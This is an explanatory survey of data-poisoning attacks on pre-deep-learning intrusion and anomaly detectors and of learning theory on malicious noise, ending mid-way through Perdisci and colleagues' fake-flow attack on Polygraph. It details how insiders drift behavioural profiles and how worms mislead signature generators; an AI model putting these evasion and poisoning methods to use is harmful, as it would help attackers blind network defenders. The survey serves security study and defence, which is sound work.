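# Poisoning of intrusion and anomaly detectors before deep learning

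## Detectors that learned from untrusted traffic, 1987 to 2004

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or network for signs of attack. From the late 1980s on, researchers built systems that learned from data what a given user normally does, what requests to a given server normally look like, or which bytes a new worm carries. The data came from the machines and networks being monitored, so anyone who could log in or send a packet could contribute training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker controls part of this data to change what the system learns. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on intrusion detectors in the mid-2000s, well before deep learning, and the problem returned on a larger scale when developers began training language models on text from the open web.

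### Signatures, anomalies and the price of false alarms

A signature is a pattern, usually a set of byte strings, that a filter uses to recognize and block an attack. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) used the simplest form against worms: a destination port and one fixed sequence of bytes. If a connection to that port carries those bytes, the filter treats it as the worm. A well-chosen signature seldom matches harmless traffic, but it is useless against an attack that nobody has seen yet.

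An anomaly detector learns a model of normal behavior and raises an alarm when new data deviate from it. It doesn't require knowledge of specific attacks, so it can detect new ones, but it also raises alarms about new behavior that is harmless.

Both can fail by missing an attack (a false negative) or by raising an alarm over harmless activity (a false positive). False positives look like the milder fault. They are expensive all the same, because attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a small site with a few dozen users whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day, an audit record being the log entry for a single action such as opening a file. He assumed two intrusions a day, each of which touches ten records. An arbitrary record is then part of an intrusion with probability P(I)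 = 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm A is real:

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

If the detector catches every intrusive record and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, it produces 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, it produces about 1,000 false alarms for the same 20 true ones, and only 2% are real. The detection rate affects this share much less. If it falls from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls from 67% to 58%.

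Axelsson chose plausible values for his inputs and did not measure them, but his conclusion depends only on harmless records outnumbering intrusive ones by a huge factor. He expected a security officer in this position to learn to ignore the alarms. He also cited lore from physical security that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards lax. An attacker may therefore be able to make a detector useless by modestly raising its false-positive rate, without having to hide from it.

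### Learning what one user normally does

Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Subjects, mostly users, act on objects such as files and programs, and the operating system writes an audit record of each action. From these records the detector builds a profile, a statistical summary of a subject's usual behavior, such as the number of logins a day or the processor time used in a session. An observation far outside the profile counts as an anomaly. Denning assumed that a break-in or an abuse of privileges would show up as unusual use of the machine.

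SRI turned the model into a working system, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES). *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a prototype that already learned its subjects' behavior adaptively. By the time of *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992), one copy was monitoring Sun workstations at SRI and another was monitoring an IBM mainframe at the FBI. IDES updated its statistical profiles every day and also ran hand-written rules for known kinds of intrusion. Its successor, NIDES (Next-Generation IDES), kept both the statistics and the rules.

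Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, documented the learning part in full. NIDES kept two descriptions of each user. The long-term profile summarized months of activity on measures such as commands run, files opened and processor time; the short-term profile covered the last few hundred audit records. For most measures, a number Q expressed how far the short-term profile lay from the long-term one. The program then looked up how often this user's past activity had produced a Q at least that large and converted the frequency into a score S. A Q in the top 5% of the user's own history gave S = 1.96, and no S could exceed 4. The overall score was the average of the squares over all n measures,

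T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / n,

and a T² above a threshold raised an alarm. Around midnight NIDES multiplied the old counts in the long-term profile by a decay factor and added the day's activity. Javitz and Valdes recommended a decay factor that halves the weight of old data every 30 days.

Security systems learned from whatever their users did partly because there was little else to learn from. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from the 1930s, the best possible test for telling a user from an intruder flags the behaviors x with the highest ratio m(x)/n(x), where n(x) is the probability that the legitimate user produces x and m(x) the probability that an intruder does. Nobody knew m(x), because recorded intrusions were scarce. Javitz and Valdes wrote that with such data they would probably have put a trained classifier into NIDES, though they also doubted that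 future intrusions would resemble past ones. Detectors therefore relied on n(x), which they had to estimate from the behavior of the same person they were monitoring for signs of intrusion.

Javitz and Valdes also could not estimate n(x) just once. They wanted a separate profile for each user because people differ, and the profiles had to be updated as users changed projects and jobs. On a system with 2,000 users, the update had to finish overnight, which left about 25 seconds per profile. It also had to run without a statistician, since one would usually not be available. In practice, this meant that each day's activity became part of the next day's norm without anyone vetting it.

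### The patient insider

NIDES developers Javitz and Valdes noted that the statistical component would find nothing anomalous in a user who routinely exploited an operating system flaw to gain administrator rights and then dropped them again. Because the user had always done this, the profile would record it as normal. Denning had conceded in 1987 that a person might also escape detection by changing their behavior gradually. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1994) included a slide in *Next Generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES) Training Course* warning people who were about to install the system that the statistical approach is vulnerable to a user "slowly moving to a new norm" and to one who slowly widens the range that counts as normal.

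With a 30-day half-life and steady activity, the last 30 days make up half the weight of the long-term profile, and the last 60 days make up three quarters. Someone who wants to copy files from a directory unrelated to their job can open a few of them every day while keeping T² under the threshold. After two or three months, use of the directory will be part of their normal profile.

Widening the range exploits the step from Q to S. S depends on how often a large Q has occurred before, so a user who becomes a little more erratic each week can lower S by filling the history with large values. If a deviation that was in the top 5% of that history moves to the top 30%, its S falls from 1.96 to about 1.04, and its contribution to the sum in T² falls from 3.8 to 1.1, although the behavior is the same.

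Anderson and colleagues listed some possible remedies: default profiles, profiles for whole groups of users, tests for trends, and rules that forbid certain acts regardless of the profile. The slide includes no experiment supporting any of them, and some have weak points that Javitz and Valdes had themselves described. Haystack, an older detector, had a trend test that compared a user's last five sessions with the last twenty and looked for a shift in the median. Such a test misses behavior that spreads toward both larger and smaller values, which is one way to widen a normal range. A group profile is harder for one person to move, but it works only where people in the same job use the computer in similar ways. I expect rules to be the hardest of the four to train away, but they stop only the acts that somebody thought to forbid, so they give up the main reason for having an anomaly detector.

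### Worms, and detectors that read packets

Every IDES user had an account and a name, but on a network anyone who sends a packet contributes to the data. By the early 2000s the senders included worms, programs that break into a machine through a software flaw and use it to attack others. Kim and Karp cite an estimate of $2.6 billion in lost productivity for Code Red, which spread in 2001. Slammer spread far faster in January 2003. David Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the time, network operators produced signatures by comparing notes and studying packet traces by hand, which took hours or longer. Simulations that Kim and Karp cite suggest that patching had to begin before a worm had infected 5% of vulnerable machines to keep it from ever infecting more than half of them.

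One response was to take anomaly detection down to the level of the packet. PAYL, which Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo presented in *Anomalous Payload-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet's payload, the content that the packet carries. For each port and payload length it learns the mean frequency mᵢ of every byte value i and its standard deviation sᵢ. A new packet with frequencies xᵢ gets the score

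d = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| / (sᵢ + α),

where the sum runs over all 256 values and the small constant α prevents division by zero. Ordinary web requests consist mostly of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, whereas a worm's machine code has a quite different mix, so its d is large. PAYL needs no labels. It trains on the site's own traffic, and the means can absorb new packets one at a time. In one test on web traffic Wang and Stolfo reported nearly 100% accuracy with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is one in 1,000, the rate at which 98% of the alarms in Axelsson's example were false, though he counted audit records and not packets. Later detectors applied the same idea of a learned norm to whole networks, among them those that use principal component analysis.

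Other groups tried to generate signatures automatically. Honeycomb, by Christian Kreibich and Jon Crowcroft (2004), ran on a honeypot, a decoy machine that offers no real service, so all traffic to it is suspect. It compared pairs of connections to the same port, extracted the longest string of bytes they had in common, and output that string as a signature. In a day on an ordinary cable-modem line, it produced signatures for Slammer and Code Red II.

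EarlyBird, which Sumeet Singh and colleagues described in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004), read all the traffic on a link instead of using a decoy. It made a signature from any string that recurred often and travelled between many different sources and many different destinations. The second condition distinguished worms, which spread from many machines to many others, from content such as a popular web page, which also recurs but comes from a few servers.

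Autograph worked in two stages. First, its flow classifier sorted connections, or flows, into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. Kim and Karp deliberately used a crude criterion: once an outside address had failed to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses, Autograph treated it as a scanner and put all its successful connections into the suspicious pool for the next 24 hours. When the suspicious pool held enough flows for one port, the signature generator cut their payloads into blocks, counted how many flows contained each block, and proposed the most common blocks as signatures. It ended a block wherever a fingerprint of the last few bytes matched a preset value, so an inserted byte changed only the blocks around it, whereas with fixed-length blocks it would have shifted every block that followed. Polygraph, from 2005, extended this approach to worms that rewrite themselves.

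Kim and Karp knew that their classifier would let innocent flows into the suspicious pool, but they counted on worm traffic being common enough there to outweigh such mistakes. That is reasonable when the mistakes are accidental, but any outsider can also put flows into the pool on purpose by scanning a few addresses first.

### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can get a worm past PAYL by evasion or poisoning. Evasion leaves the model unchanged and pads the worm with filler until its byte frequencies resemble those of ordinary requests. To poison the model, the attacker can spend weeks sending the server harmless requests with an odd mix of bytes while PAYL is still learning, until it accepts the worm's own mix. Retraining on fresh traffic may help a site against evasion, but it gives a poisoner another opportunity.

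Marco Barreno and colleagues named these differences in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They called attacks that influence training "causative" and attacks that only probe or exploit a finished model "exploratory". They also classified attacks by the damage done. An integrity attack makes the detector miss intrusions, as the patient insider does with NIDES. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false alarms, that the detector becomes unusable.

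An integrity attack has to change how the model classifies the particular intrusion the attacker wants to hide. An availability attack, on Axelsson's figures, only has to turn one harmless event in a thousand into an alarm. It also does more direct harm when the target is a signature generator, because the generator's output can go straight to a filter. A bad signature then blocks legitimate users before any operator can dismiss it as a false alarm.

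## How much malicious data a learner can tolerate: the theory from 1985

An attacker who can add to a detector's training data usually supplies only a share of it, because ordinary users produce the rest. In 1985, two years before Denning published her model, learning theorists began to ask how much damage a given share can do. They wanted limits that hold for every learning algorithm.

### Probably approximately correct learning

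Leslie Valiant introduced the framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. An instance is whatever the learner has to classify, such as a network flow. A concept is a rule that divides instances into two kinds, such as attacks and harmless flows. One concept, the target, gives the true labels. The learner is given the class of concepts that contains the target, but not the target itself. It receives random instances from some distribution D with their labels, and outputs a rule called the hypothesis. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh instance from D. For every target in the class and every D, a PAC learner must achieve an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample.

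Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, then dropped the assumption that all examples are correct. In his model of malicious errors, now usually called malicious noise, each example comes from an adversary with probability β and from the distribution D otherwise, so β is the poison fraction. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state, has unlimited computing power, and may submit any instance with any label.

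Kearns and Li worked out the consequences in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, presented at a conference in 1988 and published in a journal version in 1993. They were not writing about security, and their examples of bad data were a faulty teacher, unreliable transmission equipment and hardware faults. They assumed malice because they saw no good reason to assume that real errors would be well behaved.

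### The limit for any learner

Kearns and Li proved their main bound with four instances and separate sources of positive and negative examples, but two instances, u and v, are enough to show the idea. There are two possible targets. Both classify u as harmless, but only the first classifies v as an attack. D produces v with probability ε and u the rest of the time.

If the first target is the true one, the adversary always submits v with the label "harmless". The learner then receives v labeled "attack" with probability (1 − β)ε and v labeled "harmless" with probability β. If the second target is true, the adversary submits v labeled "attack", and the two probabilities change places. The learner gets the same data in both cases when

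(1 − β)ε = β, or β = ε/(1 + ε).

Whichever label the learner gives v, it is wrong for one of the two targets, with error ε. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two sources of data are statistically identical. An adversary with a larger β can reach the same balance by submitting honest examples part of the time. So no learner can guarantee an error below ε when β ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

Solving the equation for ε gives an unavoidable error of β/(1 − β), which is about 1.01% when β is 1%. Out of 10,000 examples, the adversary supplies about 100. If v has a probability of 1.01%, it also appears about 100 times among the 9,900 honest examples, so the learner sees about 100 examples of v with each label. The unavoidable error grows faster than β, reaching 11% when β is 10% and 50% when β is one third. An adversary could plausibly supply one third of the suspicious pool of a signature generator such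 as Autograph, because on a quiet day the pool may hold little besides the adversary's traffic.

With enough data and computing time, a learner can reach this limit by choosing the concept that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The target concept disagrees only with poisoned examples, which make up at most a fraction β of a large sample, so the chosen concept disagrees with at most that fraction too. If the chosen concept has error e, its disagreements with the honest examples alone make up about (1 − β)e of the sample. Hence (1 − β)e ≤ β, which is the same bound. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, when β is Δ below ε/(1 + ε), a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. The sample needed therefore grows steeply near the limit, since halving Δ quadruples the first term. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class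 of concepts is.

Kearns and Li wrote that their results also covered randomized hypotheses, but for this bound that turned out to be wrong. A hypothesis that classifies v at random is wrong on it half the time under either target, so its error is ε/2. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that randomized hypotheses can reach half the old limit, ½ · β/(1 − β), for any class of finite VC dimension and without an enormous sample. With 1% poison, the limit drops from 1.01% to 0.505%. The improvement would do little for a detector's owner, since an intruder using v would still get through about half the time.

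### Learners that see only normal traffic

A less famous result in the same paper by Kearns and Li is closer to anomaly detection because it concerns learners that, like NIDES and PAYL, receive only one kind of example.

Suppose that normal activity consists mostly of one common behavior, and that many rare but harmless behaviors share the remaining ε equally. Let t be the number of these rare behaviors plus one, the extra one being the attack. Each rare harmless behavior has probability ε/(t − 1). The adversary inserts the attack into the training data just often enough to match them:

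(1 − β) · ε/(t − 1) = β.

The learner now cannot tell which of t equally frequent rare behaviors is the attack. It can accept them all and miss the attack every time, or reject them all and raise a false alarm on a fraction ε of normal activity. The required β is slightly below ε/(t − 1). With ε = 1% and 1,000 rare harmless behaviors, β is about 0.001%, or ten records in a million, compared with almost 1% under the bound for learners with both kinds of example.

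This is the patient insider's method from the NIDES training slides, reduced to its simplest form. The insider only has to make the forbidden act as common as the other odd things people in the same building do. Kearns and Li applied the result to conjunctions of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the flow contains this string and that one". With n possible conditions, a learner that sees only positive examples tolerates a malicious fraction of less than ε/(n − 1). Valiant's 1985 paper gives an algorithm that tolerates a fraction of this order, which is the best possible for such learners. For some other classes, Kearns and Li proved that using both positive and negative examples raises the tolerable fraction from the order of ε/n to the order of ε.

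### Random noise and nasty noise

In all these constructions the adversary concentrates its poison on the instance where it does the most damage. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied a milder case in 1988, in which each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half and the instances are unchanged. If one label in ten is wrong, about 90 of 100 copies of v will be labeled correctly, so a majority vote gets v right, and more data makes the vote more reliable. Kearns and Li cite efficient algorithms from that work that learn to any desired accuracy at any constant noise rate below one half. Under malicious noise, no learner can guarantee an error below 1% if 1% of the data is poisoned.

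*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) describes a stronger adversary than Valiant's. This adversary sees the whole honest sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to a fraction of about β, so it can remove evidence as well as add it. Suppose v has probability 2β. With β = 1%, v occurs 200 times in 10,000 examples, and the adversary changes the label on 100 of those 200. The learner again sees a tie, but v now accounts for 2% of all instances, so the unavoidable error is 2β.

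Choosing the concept with the fewest disagreements achieves this bound too. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain the factor of two in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*. The chosen concept may disagree with a fraction β of the corrupted sample, all of it honest examples. It may also be wrong on every honest example that the adversary removed, which adds another β to the error. Coin-tossing hypotheses lower the error here as well. Blanc gives the best possible error as 3β/2 for a learner that must handle any distribution, and β for one that knows D or has a trustworthy sample of unlabeled instances from it.

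Someone who sends packets past a sensor can add flows but can't delete other people's, which is closer to malicious noise. An insider who can edit an audit log is closer to nasty noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that how much the difference matters depends on what the learner may assume about its data. If an efficient algorithm has to work for every distribution, anything it can learn under malicious noise at rate β is also learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly β extra error. If the distribution is fixed, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any number r, there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns well under malicious noise at some rate β, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate β/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does most modern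 cryptography.

### What efficient algorithms achieve

Finding the concept with the fewest disagreements is often computationally infeasible. The standard example is the halfspace, or linear classifier, which multiplies each of d features by a weight and classifies the instance by the sign of the sum. The features could be PAYL's 256 byte frequencies. With clean data, linear programming finds a correct halfspace quickly. With even a few wrong examples, finding the halfspace with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

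Kearns and Li showed how to make any efficient learner for clean data tolerate some poisoning. If the learner needs s examples, their method runs it repeatedly on fresh samples of that size. A sample is free of poison with probability (1 − β)ˢ, which is at least about 1/s² as long as β is no more than (ln s)/s, so on the order of s² runs will include a clean one. The method then tests all the resulting hypotheses on another sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. For halfspaces over d features, this tolerates a β of roughly ε/d, whereas the limit in principle doesn't depend on d.

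Nobody improved on that rate for arbitrary distributions for many years. Progress came from making assumptions about the honest data. One common assumption is a margin γ, meaning that every honest instance lies at least a distance γ from the boundary between the classes. Others are that the instances are uniform over a ball or follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, which has a single peak and equal spread in every direction, as the standard Gaussian does. The table gives the malicious noise rates that efficient algorithms tolerate under these assumptions. The formulas omit constant factors, and some omit logarithms. The last column sets the constants to 1 and γ to 1/16, so it is useful only for comparing the formulas.

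| Result | Year | Assumption about honest data | Tolerated β | At ε = 1%, d = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | 1988 | none | ε/d | 0.004% |
| Servedio | 2003 | margin γ | εγ | 0.06% |
| Kalai and colleagues | 2005 | uniform over a ball | ε/d^(1/4) | 0.25% |
| Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* | 2009 | uniform over a ball | ε²/log(d/ε) | 0.001% |
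| Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* | 2011 | margin γ | εγ√log(1/γ) | 0.10% |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* | 2013 | isotropic log-concave | ε | 1% |

Most of these algorithms keep a small group of examples from dominating the result. Rocco Servedio's method is a form of boosting, which trains a series of weak classifiers, each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Poison is hard to fit, so ordinary boosting would keep increasing its weight. Servedio's version caps the weight of any single example. Kalai and colleagues removed pairs of examples that were suspiciously close together, since uniform data in many dimensions are well spread out. Klivans, Long and Servedio used principal component analysis, which finds the directions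 in which data vary most, and discarded the extreme examples along any direction with too much variance. Their rate looks poor in the table because the improvement is in how it depends on d, and at ε = 1% it overtakes the 2005 rate only when the number of features is extremely large.

Awasthi and colleagues came within a constant factor of the limit by working in stages. Most practical methods replace the count of errors with a smoother penalty, the hinge loss, which is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily with its distance on the wrong side. An adversary can exploit this by putting examples far out on the wrong side, where each one adds as much to the total penalty as many ordinary errors. To limit the damage, the algorithm looks only at a narrow band around its current boundary. Outside the band, all the halfspaces still under consideration give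 nearly the same answers, so poison there has little effect. Inside it, the algorithm lowers the weight of examples that add too much variance, minimizes the hinge loss on the rest, and moves on to a narrower band around the new boundary. The bands matter because minimizing the hinge loss alone tolerates only about ε²/√d under the same distributions. Long and Servedio proved a related result for data with a margin γ, showing that no algorithm that simply minimizes a convex penalty of this sort can tolerate more than the order of εγ.

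Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, assumed both a margin and a mixture of log-concave clusters, and obtained a tolerable β that doesn't shrink with ε. This is compatible with Kearns and Li's bound because their proof relies on a rare instance v that nothing else in the data resembles. Under Shen's assumptions, every typical instance has many clean neighbors at a similar distance from the boundary, and a little poison can't outweigh them. The constant in the theorem is 1/2³², or about one poisoned example in 4.3 billion. That is far too low to be usable, though Shen made little effort to optimize it.

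The strongest recent result for nasty noise has a similar limitation. In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues gave an algorithm that learns halfspaces on Gaussian data with an error of β + ε, the optimum for randomized hypotheses. Its running time grows roughly as d to the power 1/ε², an exponent of around 100 when ε = 10%. It also needs a reference sample of unlabeled instances that the adversary hasn't touched, and a network operator who had a guaranteed clean sample of current traffic would already have solved much of the poisoning problem.

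### Low overall error and the single intrusion

Even a learner at the theoretical limit may be useless for catching intruders. In Axelsson's example, intrusive records are so rare that a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of only 0.002%. An error guarantee of 1.01% therefore doesn't show that a detector finds any intrusions. Kearns and Li's stricter definition requires an error below ε on positive and negative instances separately. A detector that met it with ε = 1% would catch 99% of attacks, weighted by how often each attack occurs. But an intruder needs only one attack to get through and can choose it from the remaining 1%.

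The derivation with u and v also shows how little poison this may take. The adversary's poison had to match the honest examples of v in number, and ε was the frequency of v. If the attack the intruder cares about makes up one honest training example in 100,000, the intruder needs a poison fraction of about one in 100,000 to produce a tie. If the attack is new, there are no honest examples to match. Bounds for poisoning aimed at one chosen input came later, in a separate line of work.

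The bound can at least be compared directly with a false-alarm rate. Axelsson's site needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for most alarms to be real. To guarantee an overall error that low against a malicious adversary, the site would have to keep poisoned records below ten in its daily million. That is a worst case, in which the adversary knows the target and the learner's state, and the distribution suits the attack. A real attacker has less information, and a real detector may do better. The proof also depends on false labels, as Mahloujifar (2018) points out, so it doesn't cover attacks that use only correctly labeled examples.

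Builders of detectors in the 2000s knew of this theory, but there is little sign that it shaped their designs. Barreno and colleagues cited Kearns and Li's bound in their 2006 paper on the security of machine learning, but NIDES, PAYL and Autograph have no setting for the share of training data that may be hostile. Kim and Karp trusted the suspicious pool, which amounts to assuming a low noise rate. The theory may have had little influence partly because it describes a learner that is told which examples are positive and which are negative, and neither PAYL nor Autograph had reliable labels of that kind. The theorists were also slow to consider security. When Blanc and colleagues note the connection between their noise models and data poisoning, the work they cite for it dates from 2018 and later. Signature generators got their own limits in 2008, which count a learner's mistakes over time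 instead of its error on a fixed distribution.

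## Fake worm flows that spoiled signatures, 2005 to 2006

Autograph detected a worm by matching a single sequence of bytes, so it relied on every copy of the worm containing that sequence. A polymorphic worm rewrites itself before each infection attempt by encrypting its main code under a new key and scrambling the short routine that decrypts it. By 2005 virus writers did this routinely and free software libraries let anyone do it, so researchers expected worm writers to do the same.

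In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) described a signature generator that could handle polymorphic worms. They reported that it still worked when 80% of the flows in its suspicious pool were harmless ones included by mistake. In 2006, another group showed that a worm could often defeat the generator at a lower noise level by sending fake flows along with each copy of itself.

### How Polygraph finds a worm that keeps changing

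A polymorphic worm can vary most of its bytes but not all, because it has to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required certain fixed bytes in any working exploit. Some of these bytes are protocol keywords, without which the server never reaches the faulty code. Others are part of a memory address. Many exploits overwrite an address that the server is about to jump to, and because only a narrow range of addresses leads to the worm's code, part of the new address is the same in every copy.

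One of their test cases was an exploit for the Apache web server. Any working version contains the keywords GET and HTTP/1.1, two header lines that begin with "Host:", and two bytes of a return address, FF and BF in hexadecimal notation. The longest of these strings, HTTP/1.1 with its line break, is useless as a signature by itself because it occurred in 92.5% of normal requests. The address bytes alone occurred in only 0.008%. Requiring all the strings reduced the false-positive rate to 0.0024%, and requiring them in the right order reduced it to 0.0008%.

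Polygraph looks for such combinations automatically. It first extracts tokens, which are strings of two or more bytes that occur in enough of the flows in the suspicious pool. From the tokens it builds three types of signature. A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains every token on a list. A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a certain order. A Bayes signature is more lenient. It gives each token t the score

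λ(t) = log [P(t | suspicious flow) / P(t | innocuous flow)],

adds up the scores of the tokens that a flow contains, and matches the flow if the sum exceeds a threshold. Polygraph estimates the two probabilities from the two pools. It then chooses the threshold that catches the most suspicious flows without exceeding a set false-positive rate on the innocuous pool. In the Apache test the protocol keywords scored almost nothing, because normal requests contain them too, so the Bayes signature was in effect a test for FF BF.

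A single harmless flow in the suspicious pool can ruin a conjunction or token-subsequence signature, because the exploit's strings then no longer occur in every flow. Polygraph therefore sorts the pool into clusters, starting with each flow in its own cluster. For each pair of clusters, it computes the signature that merging them would produce and counts the harmless flows that signature would match. It merges the pair with the fewest matches, and repeats this until any further merger would cause too many false positives. Each remaining cluster of at least three flows then yields a signature. The method is greedy and never undoes a merger, because searching all possible clusterings would take far too long.

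To test Polygraph, Newsome and colleagues mixed five worm flows with up to 50 ordinary flows picked at random from recorded traffic. Even when this noise made up 91% of the pool, clustering put the worm flows together and left everything else out, and the resulting signatures missed no worms. The Bayes signatures, which don't use clustering, also missed none until the noise passed 80%. Above that, they missed every worm, because Polygraph accepted a string as a Bayes token only if it occurred in at least 20% of the pool. The 80% limit applies only to the Bayes signatures, though later papers quote it for Polygraph as a whole.

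The noise in these tests was ordinary traffic, which shares little with a worm beyond protocol keywords. Newsome and colleagues listed several ways an attacker might mislead Polygraph. One was to plant wormlike flows in the innocuous pool, so that a good signature would seem to cause false alarms. They suggested making this harder by using innocuous traffic that was about a month old. They did not list planting crafted flows in the suspicious pool.

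### A fake flow for every worm flow

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, described an attack in which a worm also sends a fake flow to a machine whenever it tries to infect it. The fake flow resembles the worm and uses the same protocol keywords, but lacks the strings that make the exploit work. The fake flow doesn't have to infect anything, so the worm's author can fill the rest of it freely.

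The fake flow enters the suspicious pool because it travels with the worm. A honeypot records both, and Autograph takes both because they come from the same scanning address. PAYL, if a site uses it as a flow classifier, flags the fake too, because it only counts bytes and the fake consists largely of the worm's own bytes in a different order. The worm's author doesn't need to know which of these classifiers a site uses.

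A small invented example shows what happens next. Suppose the pool holds three worm flows and their three fakes. All six contain the usual protocol keywords, and the worm flows also contain the exploit string XY. The first worm flow shares the random strings QJWZK and VBXPG with its own fake. The second and third worm flows each share two other random strings with their fakes. Polygraph now compares the possible mergers:

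| Merged pair | What the flows have in common |
|---|---|
| Two worm flows | keywords and XY |
| A worm flow and its own fake | keywords and ten random bytes |
| Any other pair | keywords only |

A signature made only of keywords would match much normal traffic, so Polygraph rejects it. It chooses whichever of the other two signatures matches fewer innocuous flows. Perdisci and colleagues used a simplified model in which each byte of a signature matches normal traffic independently with the same probability p, so a signature of b bytes matches with probability p^b. A ten-byte signature matches far less often than a two-byte one, so Polygraph merges the worm flow with its fake. It does the same with the other two worm flows. Merging any two of these pairs would leave only the keywords, so the clustering stops.

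Polygraph never clusters the worm flows together, so it never isolates XY. Any signature it makes from a pair contains random strings that the next copy of the worm won't have. If the minimum cluster size is three, a pair produces no signature at all.

The outcome isn't certain, because two worm flows may share a random string by chance, besides the exploit string. Their merged signature may then match no innocuous flow, just like the merged signature of a worm flow and its fake. Perdisci and colleagues assumed that the algorithm then picks one of the mergers at random. Such coincidences are common. Newsome and colleagues had found that signatures from only two worm flows always missed later copies of the worm, because they included strings that the two flows shared by chance.

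### Counting one string many times

The random strings don't affect Bayes signatures because each occurs in only one worm flow and its fake, which is usually too rare for a Bayes token. Five fakes for every worm flow would make the exploit string too rare as well, but Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs fewer fakes. It gives some harmless traffic a higher score than the worm.

Suppose half of the suspicious flows are worms and half are fakes. The exploit string occurs in every worm, in none of the fakes, and in one innocuous flow in 10,000, so its score, using natural logarithms, is ln(0.5/0.0001) = 8.5. Every fake contains the text ABCDEFGHIJ, which stands for something ordinary, such as a browser's name, that occurs in 10% of innocuous flows. This text scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.6, which is far too low to matter.

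If the fakes instead contain the six overlapping five-letter fragments of the text (ABCDE, BCDEF and so on up to FGHIJ), each fragment becomes a token with a score of about 1.6. A normal request that contains the whole text contains all six fragments, so it scores 9.7, while the worm still scores 8.5. No threshold can catch the worm without also blocking these requests. A threshold of 8 catches every worm but blocks 10% of normal traffic. A threshold of 9 misses every worm and still blocks that 10%, and a threshold of 10 matches neither.

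The attack works because Bayes signatures treat tokens as independent, so each one counts as new evidence. But overlapping fragments of the same text always appear together in normal traffic, so six of them are no more evidence than one. To avoid double counting, Polygraph counted a repeated token only once and ignored a token that occurred only as part of a longer one. Neither safeguard helps here, because the fragments are all different and the fakes contain them separately.

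The attack on clustering still works with the fragments added, even though all the fakes now have something in common that Polygraph could use to group them. The fragments also occur in a good deal of normal traffic, so a signature made from them would cause too many false positives and Polygraph would reject the merger. A single fake flow can therefore work against all three signature types.

Suitable text was easy to find. In 5,000 recorded web requests, Perdisci and colleagues found about 300 strings that each occurred in 5% to 20% of the requests, many of them related to header fields that certain browsers add. "Firefox/0.10.1" occurred in 12.2% and "shockwave-flash" in 11.9%. In the part of one Bayes signature that they published, FF BF has a score of 8.5, while the eleven fragments of "shockwave-flash" add up to 15.6.

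### The experiments

Polygraph's software was not publicly available, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They recorded web requests on a busy academic network in October and November 2004 and used 100,459 of them as the innocuous pool. Seven of these requests matched the pattern of the Apache exploit, so a correct signature would have had a false-positive rate of about 0.007%. Their simulated Apache worm had random bytes everywhere except in the protocol keywords and the bytes FF BF. Each fake flow shared two random five-byte strings with its worm flow. They measured missed attacks on 100 further variants of the worm.

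They first attacked the Bayes signatures alone, with ten worm flows and ten fakes in the suspicious pool, a noise level of 50%. In the attack's most successful test, the signature at its best threshold, 9.5, caught every worm but also matched 11.74% of the innocuous flows, about 1,700 times the rate of a correct signature. At any higher threshold it missed every worm. Since Polygraph limits the false-positive rate when it sets the threshold, it would have produced a signature that caught no worms. An operator who used the 9.5 threshold anyway to stop the worm would have blocked nearly 12% of normal requests.

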